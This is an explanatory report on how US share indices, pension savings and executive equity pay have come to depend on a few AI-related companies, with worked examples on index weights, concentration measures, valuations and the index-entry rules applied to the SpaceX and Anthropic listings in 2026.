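# Financial concentration in AI firms and the incentives of investors and executives

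## How savings and executive pay come to depend on share prices

Financial concentration in AI firms means that share markets, and the savings and pay tied to them, depend on a small number of companies whose value rests heavily on artificial intelligence. These companies develop AI models, make the chips that train and run them, or own the data centres that house the chips. Together they account for a large part of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, so a warehouse worker with an ordinary retirement account probably owns part of them without having chosen them. The companies' executives usually own a good deal more, because much of their pay comes in shares.

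This matters for AI policy because some people want to slow or pause AI development for safety reasons. A slowdown would probably cost somebody money. How much the losers would lose, and whether they would have any say over the pace of development, depends on how an index works, who carries the risk in a pension, what an executive's contract pays out for, and which shares carry votes.

### Index weights and free float

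The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, defines market capitalisation in its *Investor Bulletin* on index funds as a company's share price multiplied by the number of its shares. In a capitalisation-weighted index, each company counts in proportion to its market capitalisation. The *Index Mathematics Methodology* of S&P Dow Jones Indices, which produces the S&P 500, compares the simplest index of this kind to a portfolio of all the available shares of every company in the index. For the S&P 500, that portfolio would be worth trillions of dollars, so the firm divides the total by a scaling number to get a readable index level.

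Suppose an index holds three companies, A, B and C, each worth $100 billion. A's share price then doubles while B's and C's stay the same.

| Company | Value before | Weight before | Value after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100bn | 33.3% | $200bn | 50% |
| B | $100bn | 33.3% | $100bn | 25% |
| C | $100bn | 33.3% | $100bn | 25% |
| Whole index | $300bn | 100% | $400bn | 100% |

A has grown from a third of the index to half of it, without funds that track the index having to buy any more of its shares. A saver who started with $300 in such a fund, $100 in each company, now has $400, half of it in A. The next $100 they pay in will buy $50 of A, compared with $33 at the start. The saver is also more exposed to a fall in A's price. If that price halves now, the fund will lose a quarter of its value, whereas at the start it would have lost a sixth.

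Real indices add a correction for shares that hardly ever come up for sale. Under its *S&P Float Adjustment Methodology* (2026), S&P Dow Jones Indices sorts shareholders by type, whatever their actual intentions. It leaves out the holdings of officers and directors, venture capital firms, other listed companies, most government bodies and any individual with 5% or more. It keeps in the holdings of pension funds and ordinary investment funds. What remains is the free float, and the firm counts only that part of a company's value. If directors hold 7% of the shares and there are no other such blocks, the company enters the index at 93% of its full value. If directors hold 3% and other long-term strategic holders own 20%, it enters at 77%. (A lone 3% block makes no difference, since the firm ignores anything under 5% that stands by itself.)

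Suppose A's founder holds 40% of A. The index then counts only $60 billion of the original $100 billion, so A's weight starts lower, at 23%, but still rises to 37.5% when the price doubles. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P U.S. Indices Methodology* applies this float-adjusted weighting to the S&P 500.

S&P Dow Jones Indices also publishes equal-weighted versions of its indices, which give every company the same weight, and capped versions, which limit the weight of any one company. A fund that followed an equal-weighted index would have had to sell some of A after the rise to bring it back to a third of the fund, whereas a capitalisation-weighted fund keeps the shares that have risen, so they make up more of the fund.

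### Index funds and the two kinds of pension

An index fund buys every share in an index at its index weight, or a sample that comes close, without judging which companies deserve the money. The *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026), published by the US fund industry's trade body, the Investment Company Institute, reports that index funds held 52% of the money in US long-term funds at the end of 2025, up from 19% in 2010. By June 2026, they held $21.88 trillion, compared with $18.83 trillion in funds whose managers pick investments, according to the institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026).

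Those totals include bonds and foreign shares. Index funds that specialise in US shares owned 19% of the US stock market at the end of 2025. That figure excludes shares held by some pension funds and other large investors that follow an index without using these funds.

An index fund manager who thinks AI shares are too expensive can do very little about it, because the fund has almost no choice over which companies it owns. The SEC lists as a risk that an index fund may have less room than other funds to react when prices fall. The fund does have some influence over how companies behave, because it can vote at shareholder meetings, normally through its adviser.

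How much a fall in share prices affects a future pensioner depends on the kind of pension. A defined benefit plan promises an income. One formula in the Department of Labor's *Types of Retirement Plans* is 1% of average salary over the last five years for every year of service, so thirty years of work would bring 30% of that average. If the plan's shares do badly, the employer still owes the promised income. The employer therefore bears the investment risk, according to the SEC's glossary entry *Defined Benefit Plan*. When the employer is a state or city, taxpayers or the people who use its services ultimately bear that risk.

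In a defined contribution plan, a worker and their employer pay into an individual account, and the money is invested. The worker eventually receives whatever is in the account, with no promise of a particular income. The most common plan of this type in the United States is the 401(k).

American companies have moved a long way towards defined contribution plans. In 2010, 59% of private-sector workers had access to a defined contribution plan and 20% to a defined benefit plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Retirement Benefits in the Private Sector*. By March 2026, the figures were 70% and 14%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Benefits in the United States* (2026). Among state and local government workers, 86% still have access to a defined benefit plan.

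Savers now bear the investment risk on roughly two-thirds of the $47.6 trillion in American retirement assets, though by no means all of that money is in shares. At the end of March 2026, Americans had $13.8 trillion in defined contribution plans and $18.2 trillion in individual retirement accounts, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Quarterly Retirement Market Data, First Quarter 2026* (2026). Government and private defined benefit plans held much less, at $13.0 trillion.

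These balances can change quickly. The average 401(k) balance at Fidelity, a large manager of such accounts, rose 10% to $155,800 in the second quarter of 2026, according to the firm's *Retirement analysis* (2026). New contributions explain part of the rise, but Fidelity also cites a strong market rebound.

### Pay in shares

Executives depend on share prices more directly, through equity pay, which is pay in shares or rights to shares.

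The simplest form of share-based pay is the restricted share. The company promises the executive a number of shares, which become theirs, or "vest", after a set period if they stay in the job. An executive with 10,000 such shares receives stock worth $1 million if the price is $100 on the vesting date and $700,000 if it is $70.

A performance share vests only if the company meets a target, such as growth in earnings or total shareholder return (the rise in the share price plus dividends). In *CEO and Executive Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, a Conference Board report on US companies' 2025 filings, Tonello found that 93% of S&P 500 companies used performance shares and nearly 75% used shareholder return as a measure for long-term awards. In information technology, only around half used shareholder return, and measures such as profit were more common.

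A stock option gives the right to buy shares later, usually at the price on the day of the grant. An option to buy a share at $100 is worth $50 if the share price reaches $150, and the holder can leave it unused if the price falls to $60, which is one reason options can reward risk-taking.

Associated Press' *How AP and Equilar calculated CEO pay* (2026) covers 337 chief executives of S&P 500 companies who had been in the job for at least two years. Their median pay for 2025 was $17.7 million, with a median stock award of $10.9 million and a median salary of $1.3 million. (Medians of the parts do not add up to the median of the whole.) More than half of the companies granted no options. The figures count awards at their estimated value on the day of the grant, and what the executive finally receives can be very different. The extreme case is Elon Musk's reported $132.3 billion at the carmaker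 Tesla. Batish (2026) notes in *S&P 500 CEO Compensation Growth Slows to Lowest Rate Since 2022* that the whole amount is a stock award that depends on targets for market value and operations.

The wording of a target can greatly affect an executive's decision about pace. Some companies measure shareholder return against a group of other companies. If that group consists of close rivals, an executive may miss the target if only their company slows down but still hit it if the whole industry does, even though the shares would be worth less in either case.

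### Why expectations change wealth today

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect those profits to be. A standard textbook formula shows how strong the effect is. It takes next year's payout per share and divides it by the return investors require minus the rate at which they expect the payout to grow:

price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − expected growth)

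Suppose a company will pay out $5 a share next year, investors require an 8% return, and they expect the payout to grow 3% a year from then on. The share price is 5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03), or $100. If news then lowers their growth forecast to 2%, the price drops the same day to 5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.02), or about $83. Shareholders lose 17% of the value of their shares, even though next year's payout is still $5.

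Share prices are even more sensitive when investors expect fast growth. A share expected to pay only $2 next year, with payments then growing 6% a year, also costs $100 under the formula. If expected growth falls by one percentage point, the price falls by a third, to about $67. Much of the value of AI firms depends on expected growth, so a rumour about next year's spending can change the value of retirement accounts the same day.

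A delay lowers a company's share price less than a permanent loss of growth does. If every future payout of the first company arrived one year late and nothing else changed, its share price would fall from $100 to about $93. In practice, the price could fall further, because the company would still have to pay for buildings and staff, competitors might take its customers, and investors might see the delay as a sign of something worse. Share prices also move with interest rates and investors' mood, so a single day's fall seldom reflects investors' considered judgment of AI alone.

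### Who would lose from a slowdown

AI firms fall into three groups: model developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic; chip and equipment suppliers, such as Nvidia; and cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The largest cloud companies, called hyperscalers, build data centres on a vast scale and include Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. The groups overlap. Alphabet, Google's parent, runs a cloud business and also trains some of the most capable models. Any figure for "AI's share" of an index therefore depends heavily on which firms are counted.

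Chip suppliers and cloud companies have different interests. A chip supplier depends on new orders. If its customers put off building data centres, its sales drop quickly, and the chips it has already sold bring in little more. For a cloud company, chips are capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets. Buying fewer of them leaves it with more cash, and the equipment it already has may stay useful for longer. But a cloud company that has just finished a very large data centre needs customers to use the capacity.

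Whether a model developer benefits from delaying its next model depends on what its rivals do. Training a new model is expensive, so if every developer waited, each could sell its current model for longer and save the cost of the next. But a developer that waits alone may lose customers. Even a joint delay could hurt if investors had paid more because they expected much more capable systems soon.

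What slows down also matters. Accelerating here means shortening the time between one model and a more capable one, and slowing means lengthening it. Pausing means temporarily stopping training or release. None of these is the same as a change in spending. A company can build more data centres to serve its existing customers without reaching a better model any sooner. It can also delay a release while it continues training, which reduces its sales but may barely slow the underlying research. A pause in training might have little effect on chip suppliers if demand for existing models kept rising.

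### Votes, and the difference between interest and power

A share normally gives its owner both a financial stake in the company and one vote on its decisions. Some companies break that link by issuing two classes of shares. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, explains in *Supervoters and Stocks* that founders and managers may get ten or even fifty votes a share while ordinary investors get one. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those 10 carry ten votes each, the founder has 100 votes and all the other shareholders together have 90.

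SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, has two classes of shares with different voting rights. The Star's *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) reports that each Class B share carries ten votes and each Class A share carries one. It also reports that the plan for the company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, left Musk with a majority of the Class B shares.

Defenders of such arrangements say they let leaders pursue long-term aims without pressure from shareholders who want quick gains. Critics reply, as FINRA also notes, that leaders keep control while owning less of the company, and so lose less when their decisions go wrong. A founder with a majority of the votes could pause or speed up the development of an AI model even if nearly every other investor objected.

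A saver with a 401(k) may lose a noticeable part of their pension if AI firms' share prices fall, but has practically no influence over any of those firms. A regulator may have the power to stop a release but no financial stake in it. Owning shares also doesn't determine what a person wants, since the same saver may worry about losing their job to AI or about its safety.

For any of these companies, or the funds and pay contracts attached to them, the questions are who gains if AI grows, who actually decides how fast it grows, and what happened when slowing down was considered.

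## How much of the main US share index rests on AI firms

In late November 2026, the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 made up about 39% of the index (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts*). The five largest made up 29%, so someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index had $29,000 in those five. All five are technology giants, but some large technology companies depend much less on AI than others, and many companies that do depend on it are too small to reach the top ten. Counts that try to include only AI firms range from a little under 40% to almost half of the index in 2026.

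### Which companies to count

The narrowest common count includes only Nvidia, which sells AI chips, Microsoft, which runs one of the largest cloud businesses, and Apple. Their combined share of the index passed 21% in October, according to Hindustan Times' *S&P 500 concentration hits record*. AI shares then fell sharply. By 20 November, Apple made up almost 8% of the index, Microsoft almost 6% and Nvidia around 5%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI stock sell-off puts US retirement savings at risk*. Together, the three made up about 19%.

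The top-ten share is the easiest figure to follow over time, and it has hardly moved in a year. It was 39.7% on 28 November 2025, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' factsheet *S&P 500* (2025). Equibles' *SPY · Spdr S&P 500 ETF Trust ETF* gives 36.4% for the ten largest holdings of a big S&P 500 fund at the end of June 2026, while Chase gives roughly 38% for the ten largest companies in July. Alphabet probably explains most of the gap, because it has two classes of shares in the index, so a list of the ten largest holdings can include just nine companies.

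The weight of the official technology sector is another possible measure of the index's reliance on AI. The sector made up 39.7% of Vanguard's S&P 500 fund at the end of September, according to Money Talks News' *AI Just Topped the Fed's List of Financial Risks* (2026), and was still above 35% on 5 November, according to CNA (2026). As CNA points out, this measure is flawed because Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, three of the companies spending most on data centres, belong to other sectors.

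Some analysts therefore draw up their own lists. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counted 41 AI-related companies, which made up 48.68% of the index in October. The list follows a classification by Michael Cembalest, a senior investment strategist at JPMorgan, and includes 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Including the utilities is debatable because, although they sell power to data centres, they would still have millions of customers if no more data centres were built. Bank of America put the share of AI-related companies at 45% in April, according to Hindustan Times (2026).

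Bianco's figure dates from just after the index reached its record high on 6 October, so it is now too high. Between then and early December, AI infrastructure shares lost 22% while the rest of the index gained 7%, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Freedom Bunker's *What Happens To S&P Earnings When AI CapEx Stops Growing?* (2026). If Bianco's 41 companies did the same, their share would have dropped to about 41%. This estimate is rough because the two lists differ, but it implies that the whole index fell by about 7%, which it did. Goldman's AI infrastructure group accounts for about 38% of the market, so it almost certainly includes the big cloud companies as well as the chip suppliers.

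These counts barely reflect companies that mainly develop models, because OpenAI has no listed shares and Anthropic only began trading in November. The index depends on AI mostly through chip suppliers and cloud companies.

### Whether Apple belongs

Apple is the largest single reason these counts differ. The table shows the four November figures after subtracting Apple's weight at about the same date, with the rest of the index unchanged.

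| Count | Date in 2026 | With Apple | Without Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia | 20 November | about 19% | about 11% |
| Five largest companies | late November | 29% | about 21% |
| Ten largest companies | late November | about 39% | about 31% |
| Technology sector | 5 November | over 35% | about 28% |

Apple's accounts differ sharply from those of the companies building data centres. Its capital expenditure fell from $12.7 billion to $9.0 billion in the financial year to September 2026, according to finanzen.ch's *NVIDIA-Aktie unter Druck* (2026). Microsoft spent $39.4 billion from July to September 2026 alone, twice as much as a year earlier. Apple's growth came mainly from the iPhone.

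Share prices in November also suggest that investors treat Apple differently from Nvidia. On 6 November, finanzen.ch put Apple at over 7% of the index and Nvidia at about 6%. Two weeks later, Apple had risen to almost 8% and Nvidia had fallen to around 5%. These figures are rounded and come from two sources.

Apple should probably not count as an AI firm, but it still belongs in any measure of how much a saver depends on a few companies. A saver whose fund has 8% of its money in Apple is exposed to phone sales, whatever happens to AI.

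### Contributions to the index's gains

A company's weight shows how much of the index it makes up today. Its contribution shows how much of a past rise or fall came from it:

contribution = weight at the start × return

A company that starts the year at 5% of the index and rises 40% adds 2 percentage points to the index's return. If the whole index gained 10% that year, that company accounted for a fifth of the gain.

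The technology sector fell 6.8% in October 2026, according to CNA's *October dive for AI-related shares tests broader US stock market's resilience* (2026). The sector made up 39.7% of the index at the start of the month, so its fall took about 2.7 percentage points off the index. The index itself lost less than 1%, so the other sectors must have added around 2 points. A portfolio with equal amounts in all 500 companies would have gained about 5%, and the gap between that return and the index's was the widest since April 2009, according to Sohn's *How the AI Giants Made the Stock Market Look Weaker* (2026). Sohn gives the example of a company worth $3 trillion. If its shares fall 10%, ten companies worth $30 billion each would have to double in value to make up for the loss.

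The formula can also be used to check claims about single companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Nvidia's shares jumped 31% in late November, after the company reinstated its chief executive, and that this lifted the S&P 500 by 4.7%. Nvidia made up around 5% of the index, so its rise would have added only about 1.5 percentage points. The other two-thirds of the index's gain must have come from other shares, perhaps because investors took the news as a good sign for AI firms generally.

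JPMorgan has published the best-known estimates for the whole boom, measured from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In September 2025, the bank attributed 75% of the S&P 500's returns since then to AI-related shares, along with 80% of its earnings growth and 90% of its growth in capital spending, according to Moneycontrol's *AI boom fuels 75% of S&P 500 gains since ChatGPT launch*. Shares in the 29 direct AI companies had risen 181%, those in AI-related equipment makers 138% and those in AI-related utilities 65%. The S&P 500 excluding AI-linked companies had risen 25%.

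These figures are consistent. Excluding the utilities and equipment makers, the AI companies would have needed a starting weight of only about 29% to supply three-quarters of the index's gain, and would have made up nearly half of the index by the end of the period. The high weights of 2026 are therefore mostly the result of earlier gains.

JPMorgan's later estimates are similar but vaguer. In January 2026, *Eye on the Market Outlook 2026* (Cembalest, 2026) put 42 AI-related companies at 65% to 75% of the index's earnings, profits and capital spending since ChatGPT's launch. By June, the range was 65% to 80% for profits, revenues and investment, according to The Decoder's *J.P. Morgan sees a pile of red flags in the AI market*. These are probably shares of growth, as in the 2025 version, because the ten largest companies in the index earn just over a third of its profits, according to Advisorpedia's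 *Record Market Highs Are Masking Growing Concentration Risks in Portfolios*, and 42 companies seem unlikely to earn twice that or more.

Other analysts, who count fewer companies as AI firms, also find that these firms contributed far more to the index's gains than their number would suggest. Advisorpedia's *The End of the Magnificent 7 Trade?* (2026) credits seven very large technology companies, including Apple, with more than 45% of the index's return in each year from 2023 to 2025. EconoFact's *Have AI-related companies driven stock gains since the launch of ChatGPT?* (2026) cites an RBC Wealth Management estimate that seven AI-oriented shares accounted for over half of the gains in 2025.

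The same formula works for losses. By early December, the stocks that Goldman classes as AI infrastructure had taken 8.6 points off the index since its October peak, while all other stocks had added 3.5. AI infrastructure therefore accounted for 169% of the net loss of 5.1 points. A percentage above 100 means that the rest of the market moved in the opposite direction.

None of this shows what the index would have done without AI. Investors who bought Nvidia would have put their money elsewhere, some of it into other companies in the index. The half of the index outside Bianco's list may have less to do with AI, but it isn't independent of it. Data-centre spending brings business to builders, banks and power companies that nobody lists as AI firms. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm that CNA cites, estimates that about a third of recent US economic growth stems from AI, partly because people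 whose shares have risen spend more.

### The effective number of companies

An index of 500 companies in which ten hold 39% of the value is less diversified than it sounds. One way to put a number on this is to square each company's weight, add up the squares and divide one by the total:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The index's effective number of companies would be 500 if all 500 had equal weights, and 1 if a single company made up the whole index. An index of three companies with weights of 50%, 25% and 25% has an effective number of 1 ÷ (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²), or about 2.7.

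The top-ten share of the S&P 500 sets an upper limit on the index's effective number of companies, but doesn't determine the exact figure. If the ten largest companies each held 3.9% and the other 490 split the remaining 61% equally, the squared weights would add up to about 0.016, giving an effective number of about 63. Any less even split within the two groups, with their totals unchanged, would give a lower figure.

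A better estimate uses the weights from late November, when Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia made up about 8%, 6% and 5% of the index. If the next two companies held 5% each and the following five 2% each, the ten would total 39% and the effective number of companies would be about 49. The true number is probably a little lower, because the other 490 companies vary greatly in size. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices, the largest company in the index was worth $4.3 trillion in November 2025 and the median company $38 billion.

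An S&P 500 fund is therefore about as concentrated as a fund with equal amounts in just under 50 companies. Many investors would consider that diversified enough if the companies' share prices moved separately. But Capital Group's *How AI is reshaping US equity markets* warns that the largest technology shares increasingly trade as a single unit. In the extreme case where all 41 of Bianco's AI-related companies always rose and fell by the same percentage, they would count as one holding worth 48.68% of the index, and the effective number would be about four. That case overstates the problem, but a slowdown in AI spending would hit many of these companies at the same time, so for this particular risk four is a better guide than 50.

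### 1965, 2000 and the railways

The S&P 500 has been this concentrated before. In June 1965, its ten largest companies made up almost half of it, according to a study by S&P Global, the parent company of the index's publisher. Over the next 60 years, three of them entered bankruptcy proceedings, and each of the ten shrank to a much smaller share of the index.

The index did well all the same, after what S&P Global calls a rocky start, because other companies grew. None of the ten largest companies of June 2025 was in the index in 1965, even counting their corporate predecessors. They joined with an average weight of 0.58%, and S&P Global estimates that they account for roughly a third of the index's growth since. An index fund would have owned each of them from the day it joined. (S&P Global earns money from funds that track its indices, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the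 history is easy to check.)

The 1965 figures also cast doubt on a record reported in Hindustan Times. It says the 21% share held by Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft is the highest ever for three companies, and that the only comparable case was in the mid-1980s, when IBM, AT&T and ExxonMobil held 13.4%. But if ten companies held almost half of the index in 1965, the top three must have held at least 14%, and probably much more. The record may only apply to more recent decades.

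Investors worry most about the comparison with March 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. At that peak, the ten largest companies made up 29% of the index, according to Ed Clissold of Ned Davis Research, an investment research firm, compared with about 40% in November 2026. Assuming an even spread, as in the first calculation above, a 29% share gives an effective number of companies of about 106, compared with 63 for a 39% share.

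The gap is much smaller for whole industries. Technology and telecommunications companies made up 41% of the S&P 500 in early 2000, according to Bank of America's figures, slightly less than the 45% it gives for AI-related companies in April 2026. Investors in 2000 had bet almost as heavily on a single theme, but they had spread the money over more companies. That did little to protect them when the S&P 500 went on to fall 49%.

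Bank of America's list also includes the Nifty Fifty, a group of popular growth shares that reached 40% of the index in the early 1970s, and the railways, which made up 63% of the whole US stock market around 1900. Bianco observes that the AI share, at roughly 49%, exceeds every peak on the bank's chart except the railways'. But Bianco replaced the bank's own AI figure with one based on the broader list of 41 companies and left the older figures unchanged. A broader list for 2000, including the power companies and equipment makers that served the internet boom, would have raised that year's figure too.

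All three earlier booms ended in large falls. That is a reason for caution, but three cases are very few, and people remember them largely because of how they ended. S&P Global finds only a mildly positive statistical link between changes in concentration and the index's performance, and both rose in the late 1990s and the early 2020s. From high concentration, a saver can judge how much they could lose if the leading companies fail, but very little about whether or when that will happen.

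### Whether the shares are too expensive

Central bankers have worried about share prices as well as concentration. In its Financial Stability Report of November 2026, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that share prices remained high, partly because of enthusiasm for AI. Of the 23 market contacts it surveyed in September and October, 87% named AI as a risk, more than named any other risk. According to Money Talks News's account of the report, the Fed did not predict where prices would go next.

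The usual measure of how expensive shares are is the forward price-to-earnings ratio, which is a company's share price divided by its expected profit per share over the next 12 months. A ratio of 20 means that investors pay $20 for each dollar of expected annual profit. The Federal Reserve noted that the ratio for the S&P 500 was well above its historical median.

Cembalest has argued that this leaves out how profitable technology companies are. According to AdvisorAnalyst's *Smothering Heights* (2026), investors pay more for their shares because they earn more, and the S&P 500's forward price-to-earnings ratio rose only about 3% in 2025, with earnings growth supplying the rest of the return. The ten largest companies earn just over a third of the index's profits and make up 39% of its value, so investors pay perhaps a fifth to a quarter more per dollar of profit for them than for the other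 490.

This argument looked stronger by November 2026. The technology sector's forward ratio had fallen to 17.1, from above 32 in October 2025, CNA reports. The whole S&P 500 stood at 17.9, so technology shares were cheaper than the market by this measure for the first time since 2017. JPMorgan also expected operating profits at US companies outside AI and energy to rise roughly 10% in 2026, compared with 27% for US companies overall, according to Asianet Newsable's *JPMorgan Says AI Boom Is Driving A 'Rare' Profit Cycle* (2026).

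But the technology sector was still up about 11% for the year when its ratio reached this low. Most of the drop since 2025 must therefore have come from higher profit forecasts rather than lower share prices. A low ratio is only reassuring if the forecasts are right. If profits come in 30% below forecast, shares that seemed to cost 17.1 times earnings will have cost more than 24 times.

Those forecasts depend heavily on AI capital expenditure, which Goldman Sachs estimates drives about half of the S&P 500's earnings growth. Freedom Bunker reports analysts' forecasts that the hyperscalers will roughly double their capital expenditure to $887 billion in 2026, then raise it by 57% in 2027 but by only 6% in 2028. The 2028 total would be a record, but chip suppliers' sales growth would slow severely because it depends on how much their customers increase spending each year. Semiconductor companies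 also keep well over 40% of their revenue as net profit, about twice their long-run average. If competition pushed that margin back to the average and sales stayed the same, their profits would roughly halve.

The cloud companies can pay for a good part of the building work from their own earnings, which makes a sudden collapse less likely. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *AI-conscious asset allocation* argues that strong balance sheets protect the boom from the defaults that ended earlier ones, but may also keep overinvestment going long after returns have stopped justifying it.

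The comparison with the prices of 2000 seems weaker after the November fall than it did a year earlier, because prices are now much lower relative to expected profits. The index's exposure to a slowdown in AI spending has not shrunk to match. An investor who pays 17 times next year's profits has less to fear from a change in investor sentiment than one who pays 32 times, but both lose money if the chip orders behind those profits stop.

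### Taiwan, South Korea and the rest of the world

The US market isn't especially concentrated by international standards. Among the markets JPMorgan compared in June 2026, only India's and Japan's were less concentrated, according to The Decoder, even though the ten largest companies' share of the US market had risen from 17% in 2015 to about 40%. In many countries, one or two companies dwarf the others on the stock market.

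In Taiwan and South Korea, the largest AI-related companies on the stock market are chip suppliers. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is a far larger part of Taiwan's main index than Nvidia is of the S&P 500. South Korea's two largest companies, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make the memory chips that AI data centres need, and Samsung's market value reached $1 trillion in 2026, according to Parameter (2026). Many South Koreans have also borrowed to buy shares, and according to JPMorgan, these loans have tripled since 2020.

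A world index fund holds a smaller share of American AI firms than an S&P 500 fund does, but it also holds Asian ones. If 60% of such a fund follows the S&P 500, and AI-related companies make up 41% of that part, as in the December estimate above, they would account for about a quarter of the whole fund, before counting TSMC, Samsung and other foreign suppliers. Emerging-market shares, among which fund managers usually count those of Taiwan and South Korea, gave investors little protection in November 2026. By 20 November they had fallen 20% from their record, twice as far as the S&P 500, according to *S&P 500 falls 10% from record, entering correction as AI trade unravels* (Nazareth, 2026).

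A saver in Taipei or Seoul may be more financially exposed to the pace of AI development than one in Chicago. But the companies that set that pace are in the United States, which has the largest cloud companies and most of the leading model developers.

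## How index rules made savers buyers of SpaceX and Anthropic

Until June 2026, an American index fund could own a leading model developer only as part of a larger company such as Alphabet. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, began trading on 12 June, and Anthropic followed on 19 November. Each IPO was the largest in history at the time. Within weeks of each listing, many savers owned a little of the company through their index funds. When the funds bought shares, and how many, depended on index rules, which several index providers had changed earlier in the year.

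### The entry rules

Index providers apply up to three tests to a new company: how long its shares have traded, whether it makes a profit, and how large its free float is. Another rule sets its weight in the index.

| Rule since June 2026 | Nasdaq-100 | S&P 500 | Morningstar US Total Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 15 trading days if it ranks in the top 40, otherwise three months | 12 months | 5 trading days |
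| Profit test | None | Profit in the latest quarter and in the latest four combined | None |
| Minimum float | None | 10% | 10% for a new listing, or a large enough float in dollars |
| Weight | Listed value, up to three times the float | Float | Float |
| SpaceX's entry | 7 July 2026 | June 2027 at the earliest | 22 June 2026 |
| Anthropic's entry | 21 December 2026 | November 2027 at the earliest | About 25 November 2026 |

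The Nasdaq-100 covers 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, and products with $800 billion in assets track it (Towfighi, 2026, *SpaceX is joining the Nasdaq 100. Here's what to know*). Morningstar's index, formerly named after the research centre CRSP, aims to cover the whole US market. Funds with more than $2 trillion track it (Morningstar, 2026).

Anthropic's date for the Morningstar index follows from the five-day rule, which Vanguard expected to apply (*Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight*, 2026). Its entry to the Nasdaq-100 comes more than 15 trading days after listing because Nasdaq combined it with the index's annual December review, which was close to the listing date. MSCI, whose indexes many international funds follow, scheduled Anthropic's entry for the close of 30 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large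 Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*.

The S&P 500 dates are the earliest possible, and the profit test may push them back. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025, and analysts at Evercore, an investment bank, didn't expect it to make an annual profit until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026.

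### What the index providers changed

Nasdaq made the biggest changes, which took effect on 1 May. Before then, a new company had to wait at least three months to join the index and needed a float of 10%. Nasdaq (2026) says in its consultation summary that the old rules kept large new companies out for too long, so the index no longer matched what investors expected it to contain. Most fund managers who replied agreed. Several individual investors objected, in nearly identical letters, that a shorter wait would give the market less time to settle on a price and could steer savers' money into unproven or overvalued shares. Nasdaq kept the 15-day wait but cut the maximum weight for companies with a small float from five times the float to three.

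Nasdaq's guide to the changes (2026) describes this limit as more conservative than the old rule. That is correct for a company with a float of 20%, which the old rule would have counted at its full listed value. But SpaceX floated less than 5% of its shares, so the old rules would have kept it out until its float passed 10%. They would then have let it in at its full listed value, and funds would have had to make one very large purchase.

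Nasdaq also had a commercial reason to help SpaceX, because its stock exchange competes for listings. SpaceX reportedly made early entry to the index a condition of choosing Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange, according to *AI: Feeding the Geese Again* (Parekh, 2026). Reuters' *SpaceX set to join Nasdaq 100, paving way for wave of passive buying* (2026) also describes the looser rules as a way to attract listings. Competition for listings can't fully explain the changes across the industry, since Morningstar has no stock exchange and relaxed its rules too.

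Since 2011, Morningstar's index has admitted large new listings after five trading days. In April 2026, Morningstar changed its float rule so that a company offering only a small percentage of its shares can enter if those shares are worth enough in dollars. Morningstar says it made the change because companies now stay private for longer, are larger when they list, and offer the public a smaller percentage of their shares. But *The SpaceX IPO*, by some of Morningstar's own fund analysts, warns that some providers are giving up features of good indexes to make room for very large listings, and that a small float makes shares harder for funds to trade.

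S&P Dow Jones Indices nearly followed its rivals, proposing to halve the wait for the S&P 500 to six months and exempt very large companies from the profit and float tests. On 4 June, eight days before SpaceX listed, it rejected all three changes. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) argued that companies should not get exceptions for size alone, and that the index already covered enough of the market. It did relax the float test for its total-market indexes and for an index of companies outside the S&P 500. Vanguard's Extended Market fund, which tracks that last index, had 1.19% of its money in SpaceX by the end of June, while Vanguard's S&P 500 fund had none.

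### How much the funds had to buy

The size of a forced purchase is simple to work out:

purchase = assets that track the index × weight of the new company

Nasdaq's guide gives the example of a company worth $1 trillion that floats 6% of its shares, or $60 billion. The index would weight the company at three times its float, or $180 billion, which in March 2026 corresponded to a weight of about 1%. If funds with $600 billion track the index, they must buy $6 billion of the shares, which is 0.6% of the company but 10% of its publicly tradable shares.

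SpaceX entered the Nasdaq-100 at a weight of about 1%, according to Towfighi, so funds tracking the index with $800 billion would have needed to buy about $8 billion of its shares. That is roughly 7% of SpaceX's float, which was worth $109 billion in mid-June. JPMorgan estimated a smaller purchase of $4.3 billion.

Total-market funds made large purchases of SpaceX, even though the stock was a small share of their holdings. Vanguard's *A small step for SpaceX; not a giant leap for indexing* (2026) shows that the company's Total Stock Market fund held $3.2 billion of SpaceX at the end of June, or 0.14% of the fund's $2,298 billion. A saver with $10,000 in that fund owned $14 of SpaceX. A week later, $10,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund would have included about $100 of SpaceX.

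JPMorgan estimated that Nasdaq-100 funds would need to buy $12.7 billion of Anthropic shares, according to Dagens PS's *Börsjättarna måste köpa Anthropic*. That implies a weight of about 1.6% in the index. At the 3 December closing price of $121, it is roughly 105 million shares, or 9% of the 1.127 billion that Anthropic and its existing holders sold in the offering. These figures are rough, since Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites an estimate less than half as large.

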